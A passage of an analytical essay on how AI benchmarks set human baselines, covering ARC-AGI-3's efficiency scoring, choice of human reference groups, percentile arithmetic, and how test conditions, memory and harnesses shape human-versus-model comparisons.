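| Highest | 0.37% | 0.50% |
| Second | 0.26% | 0.40% |
| Third | 0.25% | 0.20% |
| Lowest | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The new baseline can explain the top row's increase from 0.37% to 0.50%. That is a gain of 35%, close to the 34% that the average change in the public baselines would produce. But the new baseline can't explain why the third-highest score fell from 0.25% to 0.20%. The median finisher never uses fewer actions than the second-best player, and the new caps are no stricter than the old ones, so recalculating the same runs can't lower any model's score.

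ARC Prize seems more likely to have repeated some runs or changed some of the private games, as it did with the public ones, than to have only recalculated and rounded the scores. Rounding could just about explain the drop from 0.25% to 0.20%. The revised figures all end in zero, which suggests that ARC Prize rounded them to a tenth of a point, so a score of 0.246% would appear as 0.25% in the original list and 0.20% in the revised one. But this would mean that the model gained almost nothing from the recalculation while the best one gained a third. The rise from 0.00% to 0.10% is also large for a recalculation. The differences are tiny, and both lists show every model scoring below 1%.

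### Does squaring exaggerate the gap?

Soon after the launch, critics argued online that the formula made models look worse than they were. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person seems half as efficient, but RHAE gives it a quarter of the credit.

ARC Prize argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that half credit would be too generous, because the score should clearly separate models that are nearly as efficient as people from those that are much less efficient. Chollet added that the measure is meant to discount brute force, and described it as a fairly standard approach taken from robotics. The paper identifies the robotics measure as Success weighted by Path Length, which rates a robot's navigation by dividing the length of the shortest possible route by the length of the route it took. This is a good precedent for scoring efficiency as well as success, but it doesn't support squaring the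 ratio, since the robotics measure doesn't square it.

Squaring can also change which model scores higher. Suppose one model finishes all six levels of a game with twice the baseline actions, while another matches the baseline on the first three levels but never finishes the fourth. With a plain ratio and the same level weights, the first model would score 50% and the second 28.6%. Under RHAE, the first scores 25% and the second still scores 28.6%, even though it finished none of the three harder levels. This ranking makes sense if intelligence is efficiency, as ARC Prize defines it. Someone who wants to know whether a model can solve an unfamiliar problem at all would probably prefer the first model.

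Publishing RHAE together with the share of levels finished would help readers judge what a model can do. A game score of 25% can mean that the model completed every level slowly or that it completed only the first part quickly.

### Does the cap hide superhuman play?

Critics also objected that a model's score could fall far below the human baseline but never rise far above it. The cap prevents one faulty level from dominating a game. In ARC Prize's example, people need 20 actions to finish a level and a model finds an exploit that takes two. The ratio of human to model actions is 10, and squaring it gives 100, enough to outweigh failures on every other level.

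The higher cap does little to distinguish better play. A model that uses 10% fewer actions than the baseline on every level and one that uses half as many both score 115% per level, and the cap on game scores then reduces both to 100%. This didn't matter in practice when the best model scored 0.5%, but GPT-6 Astra later used about half the baseline actions on average. To get around the limit, *VISTA* (2026) lists total actions to distinguish between runs with the same RHAE, and *Witness* also publishes uncapped scores. *Tycho* (2026) compares an agent's play on each public game with the recorded plays of everyone who tried it, ranking the agent among people instead of scoring it as a percentage of one baseline.

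The cap is reasonable for a benchmark meant to test whether models have reached human efficiency. It is misleading only if readers conclude that two models scoring 100% are equally good, or that a model scoring 100% is no better than people.

### Would an average person score 100%?

The Decoder noted at the launch that the 100% for people and the scores for AI were on different scales. A person who won slowly counted in full towards the 100%, but a model that made the same moves would have lost most of its credit.

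ARC Prize has not published the average RHAE score of its human testers. Its table of public games allows an upper limit for five of them, in which exactly ten people played and the table lists how far each one got. Since a game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, the average player could have scored at most:

| Game | Players who finished | Highest possible average score |
|---|---|---|
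| ka59 | 3 of 10 | 44% |
| ft09 | 4 of 10 | 46% |
| vc33 | 6 of 10 | 71% |
| ar25 | 5 of 10 | 74% |
| r11l | 10 of 10 | 100% |

These limits average 67%, assuming nobody used more actions than the baseline on any level they finished. If people typically needed 25% more actions than the baseline, the average would be about 43%. These five games were also easier than most, with a completion rate of 56% compared with 42% across all public games. An average person would therefore have scored well below 100%.

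Chollet replied to such objections that the baseline is still quite attainable. Even the best first-time players used many more actions than they needed, and he expected most of the critics to beat the second-best player. He may be right, but people who argue about AI benchmarks are a self-selected group. Three weeks later, ARC Prize partly conceded the point by moving to the median, which still leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level.

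### Formula or unfinished levels?

The 4% minimum limits how much of the near-zero result the formula can explain. The best model at launch scored 0.50% in total. If every finished level earns at least 4%, the levels it finished carried at most 0.50 / 4, or 12.5%, of the total weight. The levels it never finished therefore carried at least 87.5%.

Early levels carry little weight, so levels with 12.5% of the total weight could be a larger share of all levels, up to 30% if every game had six. The model would have to finish the first level of every game and the second level of four games in five, always just before the cutoff. With the plain ratio and equal weights of the 2025 version, that play would have scored about 6%. So the squaring and weighting may have reduced the best score from 6% to 0.5%, but it would have been low without them too.

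The true effect was probably much smaller, because the 6% assumes the slowest possible play on every finished level. Two recordings in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* show how much of the lost score came from slow play and how much from failing to finish levels. Both show Opus 4.7, a slightly later model, playing public games in which it finished only the first level.

| | ka59 | ar25 |
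|---|---|---|
| Levels in the game | 7 | 8 |
| Score | 2.04% | 0.15% |
| Score if it had matched the baseline on level 1 | 3.57% | 2.78% |
| Points lost through slow play on level 1 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Points lost through unfinished levels | 96.4 | 97.2 |

On ka59, the model finished the first level in 37 actions, and its score implies a human baseline of about 28. ARC Prize found from the model's written reasoning that it had misunderstood what a click does. The mistake did no harm on the first level, but on the second, which required pushing shapes into matching places, the model kept clicking on the targets and got no further. On ar25, it took more than four times the baseline number of actions to finish the first level, so squaring cut its credit there from 23% to 5%. Even without squaring, its score for the whole game would have been only 0.65%.

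People finished far more levels than the models did. The revised paper counts 1,614 completed levels in 340 human sessions on the public games. The plays in ARC Prize's table included about 2,540 levels, so people finished around 63% of them. The models' official scores come from the harder private games, where people would presumably have finished fewer levels, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is too wide for the scoring formula to have created it.

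*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports that once a frontier model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to matter more, since it thought models might solve the games and still need far more exploration than people.

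## Which people should be the reference point?

ARC-AGI-3 compares models with the median player who finished a level. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the players were members of the public who came to a testing centre in San Francisco on weekdays. The baseline would probably have been different if ARC Prize had tested teenagers in Jakarta or professional game designers on the same games. Each baseline supports a claim about a different group, so none is right for every purpose.

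There are six main candidates:

| Reference group | What a model shows by matching it | How the comparison can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A random adult | It does as well as most people would without preparation | On a specialised test most adults are guessing, so the bar is very low |
| An educated adult | It does as well as people with a certain amount of schooling | "Educated" can mean a school diploma or mastery of ten subjects |
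| A trained specialist | It can compete with people who do this work | A specialist in one field is a layperson in the others |
| The best individual | Nobody in the group did better | Part of the best score is luck |
| A team | It does as well as people working together | The score depends on the team's size, mix of skills and rules |
| Anyone at all | It can do whatever at least one person in the group could do | No single person may come close to this score |

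A model can score above one reference group and below another on the same test. Suppose a test has 25 questions in each of four fields. An average adult solves 20% in every field, and a specialist solves 80% in one field and 20% in the other three. A model that solves 30% in every field scores higher overall than the average adult but lower than the specialist, who averages 35%.

| Reference group | Human score | The model's 30% is |
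|---|---|---|
| One average adult | 20% | above |
| One specialist, on the whole test | 35% | slightly below |
| Four specialists, each answering only in their own field | 80% | far below |
| Four specialists, counting a question if anyone solves it | 90% | far below |
| Ten average adults, counting a question if anyone solves it | 89% | far below |

The last two rows assume that people succeed or fail independently of one another. If so, ten average adults together do about as well as four specialists, although each of the ten would typically score only 20%. Real people tend to fail on the same hard questions, so their pooled score would be lower. It would still tend to rise with each person added, so a pooled score is hard to interpret without knowing how many people were pooled.

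A specialist's score depends on whether it covers the whole test or only the questions in their field. If the model improves to 50%, it will beat every specialist on the whole test, but each specialist will still score 30 points higher than the model in their own field. Someone deciding whether to consult a specialist needs the comparison within that specialist's field.

Using the best individual as the reference adds an element of luck. If ten people each have a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on a 20-question test, the best of them will score about 67% on average. Beating a champion may also show skill at only that one task. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet gives the example of OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions took only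 days to find ways to beat it reliably.

### How educated is an educated adult?

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) is unusually explicit about whom to test. It proposes comparing an AI system with a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school (high school in the United States). The paper divides the abilities that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, planning and other executive functions, and social cognition. For each faculty, the system and the people would complete the same private tasks, with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. The researchers would then report what share of the people the system outperformed on each faculty.

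Burnell and colleagues want to sample widely, but they also want to predict how a system will do in real situations, which often require knowledge that people develop fully only as adults, usually with the help of formal education. They compromise by requiring a diploma.

The effect of requiring a high school education depends on the country. In the United States, roughly 9% of adults have not finished high school and 37% have at least a bachelor's degree. Even if everyone without a diploma scored below everyone with one, leaving them out would only move the median from the 50th to about the 55th percentile of all adults. In a country where half of adults never finished secondary school, it could move to the 75th. Testing only Americans with a bachelor's degree could move it above the 80th. Burnell and colleagues do not name a country, so two laboratories could follow their proposal and get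 quite different baselines.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set a higher standard in *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their framework adapts tests from human psychology to measure ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. They warn that the total can hide a crippling weakness, because a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything new.

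Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure what well-educated individuals can often do, not a "superhuman aggregate" of everything such people know between them, which avoids holding a model to a standard that no person meets. But they say a score of 100% stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested abilities, not for someone with a college degree. Many graduates would miss at least one of their sample questions, which cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the value of a constant in an integral.

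*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates this definition highly because it names its reference group precisely and relies on population norms. That rating seems too generous, because the main table of scores has rows for GPT-4 and GPT-5 but none for people, so a reader can't tell whether a typical graduate would score 95% or 75%. GPT-5's 57% is the share of a list of abilities that it passed, not a percentage of an educated adult's ability.

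### Percentiles of which group?

A percentile is more informative than a comparison with the average because it shows what share of people a model beats, but it still depends on who those people are. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which ranks AI systems by performance and breadth, compares them only with adults who already have the relevant skill. For example, it would compare a model's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

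| Level | Minimum performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than all people |

A system must perform at a given level on most cognitive tasks to count as an AGI at that level. Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks, or how many of them a system must pass.

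Restricting the comparison to skilled adults can raise the bar a great deal. If a share s of adults have a skill and everyone else does worse, the q-th percentile among the skilled corresponds to this percentile among all adults:

1 − s(1 − q).

If one adult in ten can program, a "Competent" programmer is better than 95% of adults. The result also depends on who counts as able to program. The bar is lower if that group includes everyone who once took a programming course than if it includes only professionals. The rule is hard to apply to the games in ARC-AGI-3, because nobody has the skill before the first run.

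Combining percentiles across several abilities causes a subtler problem. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can "match the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of people may score below the system on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score below a system exactly at the median on every faculty. Human abilities are in fact positively correlated. If scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the share would rise to one in eleven, and the other ten would still beat the system on at least one faculty.

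By the same calculation, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten faculties. A system above the median on all ten would have a more even profile than most people, though each of its scores might be ordinary.

Showing that a model exceeds a high percentile also takes a large sample. By the same calculation used earlier for a model that fails every task, a model that beats all of nine randomly chosen testers beats at least 72% of the population they came from, with 95% confidence. With 100 testers the share is 97%, and it takes about 300 to reach 99%. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. They prefer the 99th percentile, and add that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability.

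### Learning as efficiently as a person

Chollet judges intelligence by how quickly people learn, not by what they know. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get similar practice on tasks they could not prepare for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Schooling should matter less by this standard, because Chollet wants test tasks that don't depend on any acquired knowledge. Schooling and other experience may still matter somewhat, since someone who has played puzzle games for years probably has some advantage in a new one.

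Some papers question the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to human reference points more generally. It argues that human cognition is not really general, so definitions like that of Hendrycks and colleagues are needlessly narrow, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead.

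Chollet agrees that human intelligence is specialised. When researchers asked people to find the longest route through a set of points rather than the shortest, people did worse than one of the simplest possible rules. But Chollet draws the opposite conclusion, because any measure of intelligence has to cover some range of tasks, and the tasks that matter to people are the only range researchers can meaningfully assess at present. This is a good reason to use human tasks, but the question of which people should set the score remains open.

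ARC-AGI-3 uses two reference points. A game can enter the benchmark if two people win it, so the most successful players determine which skills are tested. The median finisher on each level sets the required efficiency. A system that meets both standards on every game matches a combination of people, and probably does more than any one tester could. Chollet noted in 2019 that people are more general as a group than individually, so this target is more demanding than matching a single person.

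### Calibrating to everyone in the world

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose a common scale for all these groups. They would measure a question's difficulty by the share of the whole world population that would answer it correctly. If that share is p, the difficulty level is

L = −log_B(p),

where B is the factor by which success becomes rarer from one level to the next. With B = 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, one that 1% can answer is at level 2, and one that 0.1% can answer is at level 3. Part of the paper adds half a level to this formula, which shifts the scale without changing B.

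Nobody has tested a random sample of the world, so the researchers started with existing results:

| Source | People tested | Text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 | Pupils aged about 9 to 14 in dozens of countries | 300 |
| ICAR | Mainly two large online samples with mean ages of 25 and 26 | 25 |
| UK Biobank | 168,415 people from a British study of adults aged 40 to 69 | 13 |
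| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the United States and United Kingdom | 401 |

A language model first rated how much each question requires each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, using a published scale from 0 to 5 or more. Language models then estimated what share of people worldwide would answer each question correctly. In one PISA question, for example, pupils work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% of the sample succeeded. In the prompt, the researchers described the pupils, gave the question and this result, and asked what share of all people alive in 2025 would succeed. They told the model to consider age, health, access to education, forgetting and other differences. They used 27 versions of the prompt for each question.

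They then converted these estimates to difficulty levels, plotted them against the ratings and fitted a line for each ability. The slope, which gives B, was about 5.1 for knowledge and 1.7 for quantitative reasoning, so going up three levels makes success about 130 times rarer for knowledge but only about five times rarer for quantitative reasoning. Without this correction, a model at level 4 on both scales would look equally impressive on each. The fit was poor for some abilities. For social understanding, the slope was even negative, probably because there were very few difficult questions.

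Romero and colleagues tested the method by giving five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or pupils from one country, and asking them to estimate the rate in the full sample, which was already known. The next table compares the models' estimates with a baseline that uses the subgroup's rate unchanged.

| | ICAR | TIMSS |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the language models | 3 to 4 points | 12 to 16 points |
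| Average error of the unchanged rate | 7 points | 13 points |
| Correlation for the language models | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| Correlation for the unchanged rate | 0.95 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the language models reduced the error by a third to a half. On TIMSS, only two of the five had a smaller average error than the unchanged rate, and none had a higher correlation. This comparison is rough because the figures for the unchanged rate are averages over groups, but it gives little reason to trust the models' adjustments on TIMSS. PISA fell in between, with average errors of 9 to 11 points.

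The check also covers an easier step than the final scale requires. Each subgroup was part of the sample whose result the model had to predict, whereas the final scale must extrapolate from schoolchildren or online volunteers to everyone alive. The TIMSS results suggest that this is risky. The correlation was about 0.59 for a cluster of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 for one that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues argue that the method gets worse with cultural distance rather than failing at random. That is still a serious fault in a scale meant to represent the world.

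The world population would not be a good target for AI even with perfect data, because it includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that a model may match it more easily than it would match healthy, educated adults. They want to use the world population as a unit, like the metre, and place models and particular groups of people on the same scale. This avoids having to choose one group for every purpose, provided the estimates are good enough.

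### Three benchmarks where the choice matters

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options each, shows how little general education can help on a specialised test. David Rein and colleagues reported that people who had a PhD in the relevant field, or were working towards one, answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Blind guessing would give 25%. If people guessed whenever they didn't know, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the others about 12%. A model that scored 50% would be far ahead of the people from other fields but clearly behind the specialists.

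On GPQA Diamond, a selected subset of the questions, Romero and colleagues put the expert average at about 70% and the leading models at 85% to 88%. At those scores, the models outperform people whichever of the two human groups is the reference point.

SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning with more than 200 multiple-choice questions, including trick questions, and takes its human baseline from non-specialists. Nine participants averaged 83.7%. That was more than enough to show that people outperformed o1-preview, which scored 41.7%, but it was much weaker evidence of a human lead over Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which reached 76.4% in late 2025. If the nine people's scores had a standard deviation of ten points, the 95% confidence interval for the average of similar people would run from about 76% to 91%, which would just include the model's score.

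The results for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, depend on how one counts a team. As part of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* on 30 March 2025, about forty strong mathematics students and specialists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked in eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet but not generative AI. Because people answered as teams, there are no individual scores. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* compares the teams with o4-mini-medium, which solved five problems, or 22%:

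| Human baseline | Score | Problems solved | The model is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 4.4 | ahead |
| Top of the teams' usual range | 26% | 6 | behind |
| At least one of the eight teams | 35% | 8 | behind |

The model solved about half a problem more than the average team and three fewer than the pooled teams. With so few problems, Epoch AI considered the model roughly on par with the average team. No team had specialists in all four of the advanced fields, so the average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do. The pooled score overstates it, because it gives people up to eight tries at a problem and the model only one. Epoch AI therefore estimated human performance on these problems at between 20% and 30%.

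As with the ARC-AGI panels, a fairer comparison would pool the model's attempts too. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes such a test, in which GPT-5 was run 32 times and a problem counted as solved if any run solved it.

Epoch AI also tried to extend the human baseline to the whole benchmark. Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of FrontierMath, and correcting for this raised the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled teams' score to 52%. The same correction gave o4-mini-medium about 37%, but its actual score on the full benchmark was 19%. If the correction inflated the human scores in the same proportion, their scores on the full benchmark would be about 15% and 27%. Epoch AI doubted the method but still considered 30% to 50% the most informative baseline.

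These human scores may also reflect mistakes in the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. The competition took place more than a year earlier, so its results need rescoring if any of its 23 problems had these errors. By the time of the revision, models were far better than o4-mini-medium. Digital Applied (2026) reported a score of about 88% for Claude Fable 5 on the corrected Tier 4, whose problems are harder than those in the competition.

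## Do people and models take the same test?

Even with the right people as the reference point, a gap between human and model scores can come from differences in test conditions. ARC Prize says it gave people and models identical information for ARC-AGI-3, although other conditions differed. It told both groups which actions were available, but told neither the rules of a game nor that this was an ARC test.

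| | People | Models on the official test |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Available actions, but no rules | The same, plus how to write a reply |
| Practice | About nine games in a session | Every game starts from nothing |
| Input | Animated picture in colour | Grids of text |
| Controls | Keys, buttons and clicks | The name of an action, or two coordinates |
| Memory | Their own | Recent moves and replies, without the reasoning behind them |
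| Tools | None | None supplied |
| Time per game | Request to finish at 20 minutes, cutoff at 30 | 12 hours |
| Attempts | One, with level resets | One, with a limit on actions |
| Cost per game | About $13 plus bonuses | Often hundreds of dollars |

ARC Prize also reports that both groups got the same system prompt, the standing instructions given at the start of a session. *ARC-AGI-3* prints a prompt that includes the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn", which would make no sense to a human player. Presumably people got the same facts about the games in different words.

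### Identical conditions or an equal chance?

A test can be fair because everyone takes it under identical conditions, or because everyone has an equal chance to show the ability it measures. One arrangement usually achieves both, but the two kinds of fairness conflict when test takers need different conditions to show that ability.

If ARC Prize had given its human testers the text version of a board, 64 rows of 64 characters, conditions would have been identical for people and models, but people would have played much worse for reasons unrelated to learning a game. Schools handle a similar conflict by giving a blind pupil a history exam in braille. A calculator in an arithmetic test is different because it does the work the test is meant to measure. In Messick's terms, a good adjustment removes an extraneous obstacle without supplying part of the ability being tested.

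Researchers who compare people with language models often make small changes to the instructions. In *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022), models got nearly the same instructions as people, but a list of the answer options replaced the request to answer as quickly as possible. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) had models rate sentences twice, first under the exact instructions that people had received, and then under instructions that also told them to stay between 1 and 10 and to justify each rating in a sentence. Running both versions takes little extra work and shows whether the change affects the result.

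Burnell and colleagues want people and AI to have the same tools, but they acknowledge that tools can distort a test. They note that a memory test stops measuring memory once the test taker can search the internet, and they compare crediting a model with the abilities of its harness to concluding that a calculator makes its owner more intelligent. On ARC-AGI-3, giving people the same tools as a model that can run code would mean giving a programming environment to members of the public, most of whom couldn't use it. Conditions would be identical, but the comparison would partly measure who can program.

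### When only people get to practise

Unequal practice has reversed at least one published conclusion. Earlier work had suggested that language models handle nested grammatical structures less reliably than people do. An example is "The dogs that the girl near the gates feeds are hungry", where "feeds" has to agree with "girl", despite the nearer "gates", and "are" has to agree with "dogs". Andrew Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, pointed out that the people had received instructions and training, while the models had received neither.

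When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt, containing much less than the human training, the models consistently outperformed the people and handled deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people. A reanalysis of the human data suggested that people may have done no better than chance on the difficult structures at first. The earlier gap was therefore weak evidence about grammatical ability, because it came from comparing practised people with unpractised models.

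*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) found a similar pattern on a different task. Models largely matched people when the prompt included a few examples and fell short when it didn't. This may be partly because a prompt without examples doesn't show which of several sensible replies the researchers want. To put people in the same position, the researchers gave each participant a single test question and held back the qualification questions until afterwards. The paper's discussion calls this arrangement perhaps "contrived", since people in most experiments get practice trials first.

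ARC-AGI-3's human testers got practice with the format, although ARC Prize describes their plays as first runs. Each game was new to them, but they played about nine in a session. By the fifth, a tester would know that the opening level is easy and that later levels build on it. A model on the official leaderboard carries nothing over from one game to the next. *ARC-AGI-3* doesn't break down the human results by position in the session, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

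Models have had another kind of exposure through their training data. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a case from the previous benchmark in which Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's correct number codes for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. Its training data probably included many ARC puzzles. Private games with unfamiliar rules reduce this problem, but nobody can rule out that a developer has trained a model on large numbers of similar games.

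### What models see and remember

In HumanVQA, changes in viewing conditions alone moved people's scores by 14 points. On ARC-AGI-3, people and models don't even receive the same kind of input. A person sees objects move across a screen and clicks on one, while a model reads a grid of symbols and clicks by replying with two whole numbers from 0 to 63 (ARC Prize, *benchmarking agent* guide). Text gives exact positions but can leave information out. In a *Kepler* case study, the animation frames of one game contained relevant information that was missing from the text grid of the settled board. A harness that passes on only the final grid therefore withholds information that every human tester could see. The system from Tufa Labs, which won the benchmark's first milestone prize, gives the model both a picture and a text grid, plus a tool for zooming in (ARC Prize, 2026).

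Memory made a larger difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official test harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and kept only the moves, the boards and the model's brief visible replies. Once this history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. A board has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most 42 boards at a time, while even the efficient runs in *Kepler* averaged 330 actions per game. A person tested this way would forget why they made each move as soon as they made it, and would later forget the move too.

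OpenAI changed two settings, neither of which contains any knowledge of the games. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and it summarized the earlier conversation instead of deleting old messages, a method called compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output shrank to a sixth of its previous size because it no longer had to work out the game again at every move.

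OpenAI also estimated from the published replays that the average human tester would score 48% on these games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored little more than a quarter of that on the official harness, and four fifths of it with the two settings. OpenAI has an interest in showing its model at its best, but an independent experiment on a Google model points the same way.

In that experiment, Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, changed the official harness step by step for Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games:

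| How the harness treats old turns | Invites notes? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Drops them | Yes | 9.2% |
| Summarises them | Yes | 63.1% |
| Summarises them | No | 36.3% |
| Summarises them and returns the model's earlier reasoning | No | 71.8% |

The invitation is a single sentence that tells the model to include in its reply anything that should be carried forward. These figures are rough because each is based on one counted run per game, two runs of the same game under the first setup scored 58% and 18%, and Lencevicius chose games on which the harness was already known to matter. The jump from 9% to 63% is still hard to attribute to chance, since the score rose on all four games.

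Lencevicius also ran a simpler test that suggests why losing memory hurts performance so much. A low-cost model had to recall a fact from earlier in an episode and pick it from ten options. With the full history, it was right in 200 of 200 episodes. With a shortened history, it was right in all 200 when it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 when it couldn't. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player can always see the board, but the board doesn't state the rules the player inferred from moves that have since been dropped from its history.

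### The Duke harness

ARC Prize kept custom harnesses out of the official test because, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark is meant to measure a model's general intelligence, and a custom harness would add the intelligence of the people who built it. To demonstrate the problem, the foundation released a "harness" that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

Its main evidence came from harnesses that outside researchers developed on three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. The foundation then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University built one of these harnesses, which let the model run Python code to search its record of moves and boards. On a variant of tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the Duke harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

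ARC Prize concludes from this that the text format didn't cause the low scores, since the model can evidently handle it. It also concludes that success with a specially built harness doesn't measure general intelligence, because that success doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games.

Neither conclusion follows easily from the two results. The researchers had not developed their harness on tr87, so the 97.1% is a success on an unfamiliar game. As for the format, the harness changed how the model could read the board. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the Duke team's later version of the harness, which instructs the model to analyse boards with code because reading them directly "can introduce precision errors". Success with the help of code doesn't show that a model can read 4,096 symbols unaided.

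Some human knowledge enters through the harness. The PRO-LONG instructions tell the model that a higher score means a cleared level, that most games have a timer or step limit, and that connected shapes might be the player, walls or goals. They also tell it to use few actions, whereas models on the official test aren't told how ARC Prize scores them. People who have played video games could guess most of these things, so the hints may only make up for a model's lack of experience, but they still come from people who had studied the benchmark.

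Fox and colleagues partly separated the effect of this advice from the effect of memory. With coding tools and essentially the same hints, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% on the public games without a complete record of play and 41.2% with one. The 17-point gain came from the record, which contains no human insight. The hints could still explain some of the gap between the official score of 0.4% and the 24.0%, because the study didn't test a version without them.

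Opus 4.6, the model in the launch comparison, averaged 42.4% with PRO-LONG. On launch day, the company Symbolica (2026) had already reported 36.1% for the same model using a very different harness, compared with 0.25% on the official test. Since two unrelated designs both raised a near-zero score to around 40%, the difference probably comes more from the interface than from either team's specific techniques.

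This doesn't hold for bp35. Most human testers completed at least six of its nine levels, so its opening can't be very hard for people. Opus 4.6 scored nothing there even with a searchable memory and code, which suggests that it lacked an ability and not just a convenient interface. Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, later did better. With PRO-LONG, it averaged 97.4% over the 25 public games, counting the better of up to two runs per game. Even if it scored 100% on the other 24 games, it must have scored at least 35% on bp35 to reach that average.

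Each reading of the Duke result therefore fits one of the two games. *Schema* (2026), which describes another harness, goes further and argues that frontier models can understand unfamiliar environments and lack only the right harness. That may be true of the newer models it tested, but it overstates the ability of the models of March 2026.

Models have also become harder to separate from their harnesses. *Kepler* reports that when its developer removed the harness for a control test, the agents rebuilt it themselves. A harness that a model can write for itself during a game is part of the model's own ability. However, one perfect score in the same project was invalid because the games' source code had leaked to the agent, and no one at the testing centre had access to that code.

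### Thinking costs nothing

RHAE counts only moves, so thinking between them doesn't lower a person's or a model's score. But people have to finish within half an hour, while the September 2026 version of the official harness allows models 12 hours per game. When Lencevicius ran a close copy of that harness, Gemini 3.8 Flash typically took between 51 and 176 seconds per reply, depending on the game. At 176 seconds per reply, it would have made about ten moves in the half hour ARC Prize gives human testers.

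Thinking uses no actions, and it helps much more when the test-taker can write code. In the game m0r0, the player steers two blocks through a maze. GPT-5.5 with PRO-LONG wrote a simulation of the game and searched it for routes, some more than 50 moves long. It scored 100% in all five runs, while the version without the record averaged 34.2%. A program can try thousands of routes in a simulation without using an action, whereas a human tester had to imagine the routes or try them on the screen, where every move counted.

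ARC Prize can reasonably reply that a player who thinks before acting deserves credit, since RHAE isn't meant to measure speed or effort. Without code, a model has to simulate the game in its reasoning, which is closer to what a person does. ARC Prize accepts that PRO-LONG is a different test from the one people took, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. It treats PRO-LONG's results as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

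Repeated attempts can widen the difference. GPT-5.5 averages 41.2% with PRO-LONG but reaches 60.1% when only the best of five runs is kept, so only the lower figure is comparable with a person's first run.

Money limits models more than time does. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, while its run of GPT-6 Astra on the official harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 each. That run exceeded the $10,000 maximum in the foundation's testing policy. Strictly enforcing the maximum would have made the model reason less or play fewer games, and people faced no comparable limit.

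### Two official harnesses

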